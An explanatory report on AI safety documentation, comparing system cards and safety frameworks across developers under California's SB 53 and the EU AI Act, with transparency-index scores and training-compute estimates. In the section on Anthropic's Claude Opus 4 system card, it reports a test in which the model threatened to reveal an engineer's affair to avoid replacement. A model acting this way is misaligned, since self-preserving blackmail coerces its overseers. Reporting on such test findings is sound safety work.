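# AI Developers That Published Little Safety Documentation Before the Law Required It

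## System cards and the two laws that require documentation

A system card is a document that an AI developer publishes with a new model. It reports the model's capabilities, the risks the developer tested for, the results, and the safeguards it added before release. OpenAI and Anthropic published system cards for years before any law required them. Other developers of advanced models, including xAI, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai, published them late, published ones with little detail, or published almost none.

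Two laws now require documents from some of these companies. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers of models trained with exceptionally large amounts of computation. The laws cover some of the same subjects, but SB 53 relies mainly on publication, while most of the documents required by the EU Act go to a regulator.

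### What a system card contains

The system card grew out of an older and shorter document, the model card. Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019 as one- or two-page documents describing a model's intended uses, its limits and its accuracy for different groups of people. Today "model card" often means the page that accompanies a model's files on a download site, which gives the licence, benchmark scores and instructions for running the model but may not include any risk testing.

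A technical report is a research paper that describes a model's architecture, training data, training method and benchmark results. Engineers are its main readers. It can be long and informative and still have only a few lines on safety.

In a safety framework, a developer sets out which capabilities it would consider dangerous in any of its models, how it tests for them and what it will do when a model reaches them. A system card reports the test results for one model. Readers need both documents to judge those results against the developer's thresholds and commitments. A document's content is a better guide to its type than its title, since Google, for one, has published risk-test results in documents it calls model cards.

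Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, published in May 2025, is a full example at about 120 pages. It first describes the training data and how Anthropic decided to release the models. It then gives test results on harmful requests, bias and attacks that hide instructions in a web page the model reads. A long chapter on alignment describes how Anthropic looked for deception and other unwanted behaviour. In one invented scenario, the model read emails showing that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair. Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs of one version of this scenario. The card also reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested an early version of Opus 4 and advised against releasing it. The last chapter applies Anthropic's safety framework. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had passed the framework's threshold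 for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so it released the model under stricter protections.

### How the practice arose

AI developers first published safety documentation voluntarily. OpenAI published a system card for its image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022 and one for GPT-4 in March 2023. That July, seven American companies, including Meta, promised the White House that they would report publicly on the capabilities and limits of their major new models. Anthropic published a safety framework in September 2023, followed by OpenAI in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The widest promise came at the AI Seoul Summit that same month, when 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to define thresholds beyond which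 a risk would be intolerable, and the company was not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. The commitment to report results was weaker, with exceptions for sensitive commercial information, and there was no penalty for breaking any of the commitments. The signatories included xAI, Meta, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai), but not DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba.

In the findings that open SB 53, California's legislature said that major developers had already made published frameworks an industry best practice, but that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient" (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). European drafters also had existing practice to draw on. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared a late draft of the EU's safety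 measures with what leading companies were already doing voluntarily.

### What SB 53 requires

In *California's SB 53*, the Future of Privacy Forum describes the law as the first state statute aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. It succeeded SB 1047, a much broader bill that he vetoed in 2024.

The statute has two tiers. A frontier developer is one that trains a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and a large frontier developer also has annual revenue above $500 million, affiliates included. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model, or a substantially modified version of an old one. This basic report has seven items:

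- the developer's website
- a way for a person to contact the developer
- the model's release date
- the languages it supports
- the kinds of output it produces
- its intended uses
- any general restrictions on its use

None of these concerns risk. An ordinary model card with a contact address would cover nearly all of them.

A large frontier developer's transparency report must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its safety framework. The statute expressly allows the developer to put all this in a system card.

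They must also publish the safety framework, which the statute calls a "frontier AI framework". It must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the safeguards that follow from them, the use of outside assessors, the protection of unreleased model weights (a trained model's numerical parameters) from theft, and the risks of using a model inside the company. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new version and the reasons for the change.

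The law lets each company decide what these commitments contain. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in *SB 53* (2025) that the bill does not prescribe particular standards. The bill only requires developers to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. A developer with lenient thresholds therefore complies as long as it publishes and follows them. The developer also decides, in its own framework, how much it must change a model before the model needs a new report.

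Everything in the upper tier hangs on the definition of catastrophic risk. AGORA's copy of the statute has it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
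- acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it
- evaded the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes risks from information that anyone could find elsewhere in a similar form, and from lawful activity of the federal government. Falls in share prices do not count as property damage. The definition also excludes much of what voluntary system cards cover. Bias, harm to children, sexual deepfakes and political persuasion do not ordinarily kill 50 people in one incident, and a developer can legally omit them from its transparency report.

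Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

Frontier developers must file some reports that the statute exempts from California's public records law. Large frontier developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. All frontier developers report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. From January 2027 the office will publish a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about the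 incidents.

The penalty for a violation is at most $1 million, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. Violations include failing to publish a required document, making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, and breaking one's own framework. The penalty clause names only large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must still publish the basic report, but that clause sets no fine for failing to do so.

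Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed what the legislature had removed in response to opposition: independent audits from 2030, a maximum penalty of $10 million, a revenue threshold of $100 million, and public disclosure of risk assessments for internally used models. The last cut matters to outside readers because a company can now use a powerful model internally for months before it has to publish any report on it.

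### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 53 of the Act sets out the basic duties of model providers, and the 2026 amendments did not change it. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, every provider of a general-purpose AI model must keep technical documentation available for the AI Office (the Commission body that supervises these providers) and national authorities on request. Providers must also give documentation to downstream companies that build the model into their own products, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the model's training content using an official template. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

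The technical documentation comes closest to a system card. The list in the Future of Life Institute's *Annex XI* includes the model's purpose, architecture, number of parameters and licence. It also covers the design choices and the reasons for them, the origin and selection of the training data, and the amount of computation and energy used. Providers of systemic-risk models, the most capable class, must add a detailed account of their evaluations, with results, and of any adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Article 53 gives the public no right to see any of this documentation, and the authorities that receive it must treat it as confidential.

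Downstream companies get a shorter document. The European Commission's *Annex XII* requires it to state at least what the model is for, how it connects to other software, the size and format of its inputs and outputs, its licence, and the type and origin of its training data. The list omits computation, energy and safety evaluations. Article 53 also requires the document to give these companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, which may take more than the minimum.

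Article 55 adds duties for providers of systemic-risk models. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing; assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level; report serious incidents to the AI Office; and keep the model and its hardware secure. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* does not require providers to publish anything.

### The Code of Practice

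The two articles state these duties in general terms. The details are in a Code of Practice that independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary. A provider that signs may rely on it to show compliance, though adherence is not conclusive proof. A provider that does not sign must use other adequate means to show the Commission that it complies. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the Code's Safety and Security chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

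That chapter applies only to systemic-risk models, and it also requires a safety framework. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), the framework must define tiers of risk, justify the company's criteria for accepting or rejecting a risk, and outline the safeguards for each tier. It must also estimate when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far. The company sends the unredacted framework to the AI Office within five business days of approving it internally.

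For each model, the signatory then writes a Safety and Security Model Report, in effect a system card for the regulator. The version of the chapter in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* lists what the report must contain. The report must justify in detail why the model's risks are acceptable and state the conditions under which that justification would fail. It must include all evaluation results that bear on systemic risk, and at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the AI Office can judge the tests for itself. If no independent external evaluator took part, the report must explain why the Code permitted that. It must also describe how the company plans to develop the model further over the next six months, which developers do not normally include in a public card.

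The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, unredacted except where national security law requires redactions. A signatory acting in good faith may send an interim version and take up to 15 more business days to complete the report. It must update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with a few exceptions.

Signatories must examine four risks in every case: loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents. SB 53 has rough equivalents of all of these except manipulation. Under the Code, a signatory must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning that its model was involved, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten and other serious harm within 15.

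The Code is far weaker on publication. Signatories must publish summaries of their framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", and may remove sensitive commercial information from them. They need not publish a Model Report summary for a model that is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. How much the "necessary" condition requires is open to argument. A company confident in its own assessment could conclude that publication is not necessary. But the Code calls for an interpretation that serves the assessment and mitigation of risk, and outside researchers cannot find mistakes in an assessment they have never seen. The company makes the first judgment, and outsiders have little information with which to challenge it.

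A separate chapter of the Code covers the Article 53 documentation. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, a request from the AI Office must state its legal basis and purpose and may cover only items that are strictly necessary for the task. Downstream companies that ask for further information should normally get it within 14 days. Signatories must publicly post contact details through which the AI Office and downstream companies can request documents, and they are "encouraged to consider" releasing the documents to the public.

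### Who reads which document

The table sorts the documents by the reader to whom the law or the Code directs them.

| Reader | Document | Source of the duty | Who owes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Basic transparency report | SB 53 | Every frontier developer |
| Public | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | SB 53 | Large frontier developers |
| Public | Safety framework, with redactions | SB 53 | Large frontier developers |
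| Public | Training summary | Article 53 | Every provider of a general-purpose model |
| Public, where necessary | Summarised framework and Model Report | Code | Signatories with systemic-risk models |
| Downstream companies | Integration documentation (Annex XII) | Article 53 | Providers, with an open-source exemption |
| AI Office and national authorities, on request | Technical documentation (Annex XI) | Article 53 | Providers, with an open-source exemption |
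| AI Office | Full framework and Model Report | Code | Signatories with systemic-risk models |
| AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | Serious incident reports | Article 55 | Providers of systemic-risk models |
| California Office of Emergency Services | Summaries of risks from internal use | SB 53 | Large frontier developers |
| California Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incident reports | SB 53 | Every frontier developer |

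The table has no row for the copyright policy because Article 53 requires a provider to have such a policy but not to show it to anyone.

A developer can therefore comply with most of its EU duties while publishing very little. The only document the Act always requires it to publish is the training summary, which covers data and need not mention safety tests. A company could run every evaluation in the Code, send the AI Office a Model Report of several hundred pages and release the model with a table of benchmark scores. This would break no rule as long as the company could defend its view that a public summary was unnecessary.

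A missing system card does not prove that a company did no testing or that it is in breach of European law. When a company that used to publish nothing publishes a detailed card, the AI Act is at most an indirect cause. The company may have had to do the work for the regulator anyway, and a public version then takes little extra work. SB 53 is a more direct explanation, but only for large frontier developers and only for catastrophic risks.

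One framework can serve both laws. The *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a model text that the nonprofit evaluator METR published for an imaginary developer, draws mainly on the Code and to a lesser extent on existing company policies and SB 53. A company that adopted something similar could post a redacted version for California and give the AI Office the full text.

### When the duties took effect

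| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | EU duties apply to general-purpose models placed on the market from this date |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce the EU duties, including with fines |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 |

The first year of the EU duties was in practice a grace period. The European Commission promised in its *General FAQ* that the AI Office would treat signatories that had not yet fully implemented the Code as acting in good faith, and would work with them towards compliance. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for its own evaluations and order corrective measures. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026)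 explained. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine is €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation under California's law, which requires more publication.

The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, left the August 2026 date unchanged. It postponed the Act's rules for certain high-risk systems until December 2027, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, Mätzler reported in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

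A developer that put a model on the EU market in the spring of 2025 has until August 2027 to publish a training summary for it, even if people still use the model widely. SB 53 sets no deadline for older models. It requires a transparency report only when a developer deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, so a model released before 2026 needs no report unless the developer substantially modifies it.

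## Which developers published little, and how that was measured

A developer can document a new model's safety inadequately in three ways. It can release the model with no safety document. It can publish a document that gives benchmark scores, and perhaps the model's design, but no results from risk tests. Or it can publish a good document weeks after people start using the model.

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report, as Fortune (2025) reported. Google usually publishes risk-test results, but it released Gemini 2.5 in late March 2025 and published the model card only weeks later. Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba all published something about their main models of early 2025 and left out the risk-test results.

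Two outside assessments compare developers. One counts what each company discloses, and the other averages grades from a panel of experts.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they make public. A foundation model is roughly what the EU calls a general-purpose AI model. Of the indicators, 34 cover the resources behind the model, such as training data and computation; 30 cover the model itself, including its tests and safeguards; and 36 cover its use after release. The 2025 edition was the third, and the first to include xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

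In April 2025, the index team asked 23 companies to report on their own practices. Only 30% agreed, down from 74% a year earlier, according to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the results page from Stanford CRFM, the research centre that publishes the index. The team used public documents to write reports for six important companies that sent nothing, including xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, did not reply and received no score.

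Two team members scored every indicator separately. They agreed 89.4% of the time and settled their disagreements by discussion. The companies could then submit corrections, which raised their scores by almost 10 points on average. The team judged each company on its flagship model as of May 2025, so the scores mostly describe practice just before the EU duties began that August.

For example, xAI earned the point for capability results on Grok 3 because it posted the model's scores on several public benchmarks at launch. To earn the matching point for risk, a company must publish numerical results for most of the risks it names when it releases the model. Stanford CRFM found that xAI published none. Shortly before the launch, xAI had released a draft risk framework covering cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, but the draft applied only to future models and left the choice of risk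 thresholds to a later version.

Companies earn these points for disclosure, not safety. A company can earn the point for risk thresholds by stating that it uses none, and the point for outside testing by stating that no outsider tested the model. A zero therefore means the company said nothing or was too vague, and it does not show whether any testing took place.

The next table gives the total scores. Its last column adds up the scores on the ten indicators about risks and safeguards built into the model, which come closest to the contents of a system card.

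| Company | Model | Total (of 100) | Risks and safeguards (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | 95 | 9 |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | 72 | 4 |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | 66 | 6 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | 46 | 7 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | 41 | 3 |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | 39 | 5 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 35 | 7 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | 32 | 2 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | 31 | 1 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | 26 | 0 |
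| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | 18 | 1 |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | 14 | 0 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | 14 | 0 |

The mean total is just under 41, but the total is a poor guide to safety documentation. DeepSeek scored only three points below OpenAI overall, but it earned two of the ten points for risks and safeguards, while OpenAI earned seven. OpenAI lost points mostly on training data, computation and other matters that a system card does not have to cover.

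Twelve of the 13 companies published capability results. Only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) published risk results when they released the model. Wan and colleagues suggest this is because good capability scores help to sell a model, while published risks could give customers grounds for a lawsuit.

IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history. Its report gave numerical results for seven kinds of harm, including deception, violence and leaks of personal information. IBM put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million, so it was disclosing the details of a fairly cheap model. It also sells mainly to businesses, which have their own reasons to ask about risk. Developers of more expensive models say they have more to protect. Google told the team that its computation figures, combined with other details, could reveal trade secrets. That is a reasonable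 argument for withholding computation figures, but it does not explain missing risk-test results, since Anthropic and OpenAI compete directly with Google and publish theirs.

Meta's total fell from 60 in 2024 to 31 in 2025, and Mistral's fell from 55 to 18. Changes to the index explain part of both drops, because 55 of the 100 indicators were new and the team made several of the old ones stricter. Mistral also wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta wrote its own report both years, but it lost some points because it published less. Its technical report for Llama 2 listed the kinds of harmful content the model should avoid, while for Llama 4 it published no technical report and no similar list elsewhere.

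Mistral earned none of the 34 points for data, computation and other resources. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* quotes the company's help page: "We do not communicate on our training datasets." The EU now requires a public summary of training data.

### Why open weights did not bring a high score

Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba let anyone download the weights of the models in the table, but their transparency scores averaged about 30, below the average of 35 for the eight closed developers. The five companies with open-weight flagships averaged 50 because the other two, IBM and AI21 Labs, scored much higher.

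Releasing the weights earns one point directly. Developers that release weights also tend to disclose the model's size and architecture, and all three companies earned three of the four points for such information. But the weights don't show where the training data came from, what the training cost, which tests the developer ran or how people use the model. On the 12 indicators about acquiring data, Meta earned four points and DeepSeek and Alibaba two each. DeepSeek named none of the public datasets it used for R1, according to Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*. Even among the open-weight developers, only IBM released the code needed to train its model.

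One safety advantage of open weights is that outside researchers can run their own risk tests on the exact model people are using, without the developer's permission. This partly makes up for a missing system card. But the tests can only begin after release, and the developer cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. Outsiders also cannot work out what the developer knew about the risks when it decided to publish the weights.

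### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades companies on their safety practices more broadly. Its staff collect public documents and send each company a survey. Independent experts read the evidence and give letter grades in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance and accountability, and information sharing. Grades run from A+ (4.3 points) to F (zero). Each expert grades only some of the areas and decides how to weigh the evidence. The grade for an area is the average of the experts' grades, and the overall score is the average of the six areas.

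The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), published just before the EU duties began, covered seven companies. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantial tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with biological or cyber terrorism. Meta received a D for risk assessment, and xAI, Zhipu and DeepSeek each received an F.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025) had eight reviewers and 35 indicators, and used evidence up to 8 November 2025. The July 2026 edition had seven reviewers and 37 indicators, and used evidence up to 3 June 2026.

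| Company | Overall, July 2025 | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Safety framework grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 | C- |
| Z.ai | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba | not graded | 0.98 | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 | D |
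| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | not graded | not graded | 0.33 | F |

The top three companies kept their order throughout and stayed well ahead of the rest. Among the others, only Meta's score rose between December and July.

The overall scores cover much besides documentation, including whistleblower protection, privacy and, since July 2026, military work. For example, xAI's overall score fell from 1.17 to 0.65, but its grades for risk assessment and safety frameworks fell only slightly, from D to D- and from D+ to D. Its grades fell further in governance, from D to F, and in information sharing, from C to D. xAI returned the Institute's survey in December but not in July, while Meta returned it only in July. Because answering the survey is one of the indicators for information sharing, this may explain a small part of the change in each company's score.

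The July grades for safety frameworks relate more directly to what the companies published. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had each published or updated a framework as American and European deadlines approached. Reviewers praised Meta for working out in detail how its models could cause harm, but criticised it for not disclosing thresholds and for weak coverage of chemical and biological risks. xAI had some useful thresholds, but named nobody with the authority to act when a model crossed one.

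Mistral, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba had no published framework. Mistral and Z.ai had also broken a promise they made in Seoul to publish one, and the Institute could find no framework from either company 16 months after the deadline.

All five companies with a framework are American and the four without are not. California's SB 53 may have made a difference, because it requires a published framework, while the EU rules usually require only a confidential one. But Meta published its first version, and xAI a draft, in February 2025, seven months before the governor signed SB 53. The law therefore cannot explain why they first wrote these documents, though it may explain why they later expanded them.

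### How far the scores can be trusted

Expert grades depend on who is grading. Two reviewers left the panel between December and July, and one joined. DeepSeek's score nearly tripled in the second half of 2025 and then fell by more than half, although the Institute found no published safety framework from the company in either of the later editions. In December, reviewers gave Chinese companies credit for practices that Chinese law requires, such as labelling AI-generated content and reporting incidents. In July, reviewers disagreed about how to treat missing evidence on governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Some saw little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against a whistleblower at these companies.

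The letter grades also obscure whether a developer has a framework. xAI received a D for a published framework with serious gaps. Z.ai and Alibaba had no framework but received a D-, one step lower, because reviewers gave them some credit for having safety teams.

It can be hard to establish even whether a company has published a framework. In an earlier table of companies that had signed the Seoul commitments, the Future of Life Institute listed Z.ai's framework as published and partly in effect. The December edition urged Z.ai to make its full framework public, and the July edition stated that it had not published one. The discrepancy may have arisen because Z.ai described an internal document in its survey answers. Readers can learn little from a claim that a company "has a framework" unless they can read the document.

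The Transparency Index has firmer rules, but its method favours companies that take part. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, compared with 25 for those whose reports the Index team wrote. A company can use its report to release facts that no outsider could find, such as the cost of training. xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba did not write their own reports, which probably lowered their totals. The effect should be much smaller for risks and safeguards, because anyone can read a published system card. Anthropic did not write its own report either, and it still earned seven of the ten points in that area.

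The team could also have overlooked documents. To reduce that risk, it ran an AI agent alongside its human searchers, and a Chinese speaker checked the material on DeepSeek and Alibaba. For each company, the agent found relevant information that people had missed on 8 to 17 indicators, and missed information that people had found on 4 to 16. Some errors probably remain, though it would be hard for both the agent and the people to miss a full system card for a flagship model.

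Both indexes were compiled too early to show how developers behaved once European enforcement began. Wan and colleagues thought the EU's Code of Practice had appeared too late to affect the transparency they measured. The evidence for the July 2026 grades covers SB 53's first five months, but collection ended two months before the Commission could fine anyone under the AI Act. DeepSeek released its V4 model after the Institute had chosen which companies to grade.

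Both indexes also depend on what companies make public, plus some information the companies supply. Neither includes what the AI Office receives in confidence, so Mistral, which has signed the Code, could have done more testing than its score of 0.33 suggests. The Institute acknowledges that it often cannot tell poor transparency from poor safety work. The scores are therefore good evidence of what the public could read, but much weaker evidence of the companies' actual safety work.

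### What each developer had published by August 2025

The two indexes rank some companies differently, but both show that xAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba published much less about risk than Anthropic and OpenAI did. By the end of 2025, only the Transparency Index had scored Mistral, and only the Institute's panel had graded Z.ai. Neither assessed Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, so its record has to come from its own documents.

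The table below shows what each developer had published when the EU duties began. It includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for comparison. "No risk-test results" means the company published none that met the relevant index's standard.

| Developer | What it had published before August 2025 | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | System card for Claude 4, with risk-test results; safety framework | Full document at release |
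| OpenAI | Risk-test results for o3; safety framework | Full document at release |
| Google | Model card for Gemini 2.5; safety framework | Late document |
| Meta | Model card for Llama 4, without a technical report; safety framework | No risk-test results |
| DeepSeek | R1's architecture, training hardware and benchmark scores | No risk-test results |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3's architecture and benchmark scores | No risk-test results |
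| Mistral | Benchmark scores for Medium 3; nothing on data or computation | No risk-test results |
| Z.ai | No substantial results from dangerous-capability tests | No risk-test results |
| xAI | Benchmark scores for Grok 3; draft framework for future models; no safety report for Grok 4 | No safety document at release |
| Moonshot | Not assessed by either index | No comparable score |

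## How the laws decide which developers are covered

Both laws start from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. SB 53 applies only above 10^26. A developer's duties also depend on its revenue, the model's licence and where it offers the model.

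DeepSeek had published no risk-test results by August 2025. By its own figures, it is below both the EU and California thresholds, although DeepSeek-V4-Pro is only about 3% below the EU's. A developer below both can avoid most of the EU's duties and all of California's.

A much lower threshold determines whether the EU's model rules apply at all. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. One of the Commission's examples is a language model with only 600 million parameters that exceeds the threshold because its developer trained it on so much text. The main language models of DeepSeek, Mistral, Alibaba and their competitors are far above the threshold.

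### Estimating training compute

A simple formula gives a good estimate for most language models:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token in training, processing the token takes about two operations per parameter, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The European Commission recommends the formula for large "dense" models, which use every parameter on every token. Many recent models have a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only a small share of the parameters on each token. For these models, the parameter count in the formula should include only the parameters active for each token.

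Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, is dense. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

That is almost four times the European threshold and well under half of California's.

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, but only 37 billion are active for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to the survey *LLMs4All* (2025):

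6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

This is a third of the European threshold. Mistakenly using all 671 billion parameters in the calculation would give 6.0 × 10^25, which is above the threshold.

The Commission also accepts estimates based on hardware, which multiply the number of chips by running time, peak speed and utilisation (the share of peak speed achieved). *LLMs4All* gives 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips and 55 days for DeepSeek-V3. Applying the peak speed and 50% utilisation from the Commission's example for the closely related H100 gives about 4.8 × 10^24. The two estimates differ by almost half, but both are well below 10^25.

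DeepSeek-V4-Pro is much closer. DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens, so it would cross the European threshold at about 50 billion active parameters:

10^25 ÷ (6 × 33 trillion) ≈ 50.5 billion

In its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company puts the number at 49 billion. The estimate is therefore 9.7 × 10^24.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Share of 10^25 | Share of 10^26 |
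|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 380% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 33% | 3.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 25% | 2.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 97% | 9.7% |

Outsiders can calculate training compute this way only when a developer discloses both the number of active parameters and the number of training tokens. Mistral has said that Mistral Large 3, its open-weight model of December 2025, has 41 billion active parameters, but its stated policy is not to discuss its training datasets. The model would cross 10^25 operations at about 41 trillion tokens. The largest training set in the Commission's worked examples has 36 trillion tokens, so Mistral Large 3 could be above or below that threshold. It would need more than 400 trillion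 tokens to reach 10^26.

Moonshot reported that Kimi K2, its main model of July 2025, had 32 billion active parameters and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which implies about 3.0 × 10^24 operations of training compute. The later Kimi K3 would have needed 3.4 times as much compute as K2 to reach the European threshold and 34 times as much to reach California's. A 3.4-fold increase in one generation is plausible, since DeepSeek's total roughly tripled between V3 and V4-Pro, but a 34-fold increase is much less plausible.

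### What later training adds

These estimates cover pre-training, the long first run on a large body of text. Developers then fine-tune the model on selected examples and use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and training rewards the better attempts. Both laws also count these later stages. SB 53's total includes the original run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications", according to AGORA's copy of the statute, which gives no further detail.

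The European Commission goes further. As a general rule, it wants providers to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. If a developer generates training examples with a model and keeps them private, the compute for generating them counts, including for examples it throws away. A developer that starts from an existing model's weights must also count the training of that earlier model. But it can leave out:

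- safety evaluations and other tests that do not improve the model
- failed experiments, and research that helped only by teaching the staff something
- the generation of training examples that anyone can access
- the training of separate models that score the main model's answers
- the training of a "parent" model whose outputs the new model learns to imitate, a method called distillation

The last exclusion matters for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is only about 3 × 10^23 operations short of 10^25, equivalent to training on one trillion more tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* describes two stages of training after pre-training. DeepSeek first used fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to make specialist models for fields such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to imitate all of them. Read literally, the guidelines treat the specialists as parent models, so DeepSeek can leave their training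 out of the total, even though the final model got much of its skill from them. The second stage still counts because it changed the final model's own parameters.

The wording of the exclusion favours DeepSeek, because it applies even when the parent is the same model as the one under assessment. A respectable argument against this reading is that the specialists are intermediate steps in making one product, and the general rule covers everything that contributes to that product's capabilities.

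The formula is also too rough to settle a case this close. It leaves out some of the computation used to relate distant parts of a text to one another, which grows with the length of the text. The Commission accepts any estimate the provider believes is accurate within 30%. If a provider reports 9.7 × 10^24, the true figure could be anywhere from about 6.8 × 10^24 to 1.3 × 10^25.

### When the threshold is not the last word

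A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the 10^25 threshold, or of learning that a model will reach it. The notice can be due before training ends, because developers plan large runs in advance. The provider may argue that the model should not count as a systemic-risk model because it cannot match the most advanced ones. The provider must prove this, cannot cite its safeguards as an argument, and keeps its duties while the Commission considers the case. *DeepSeek-V4* estimates that V4-Pro is three to six months behind the best closed models in reasoning, which would be useful evidence if DeepSeek had to make this case.

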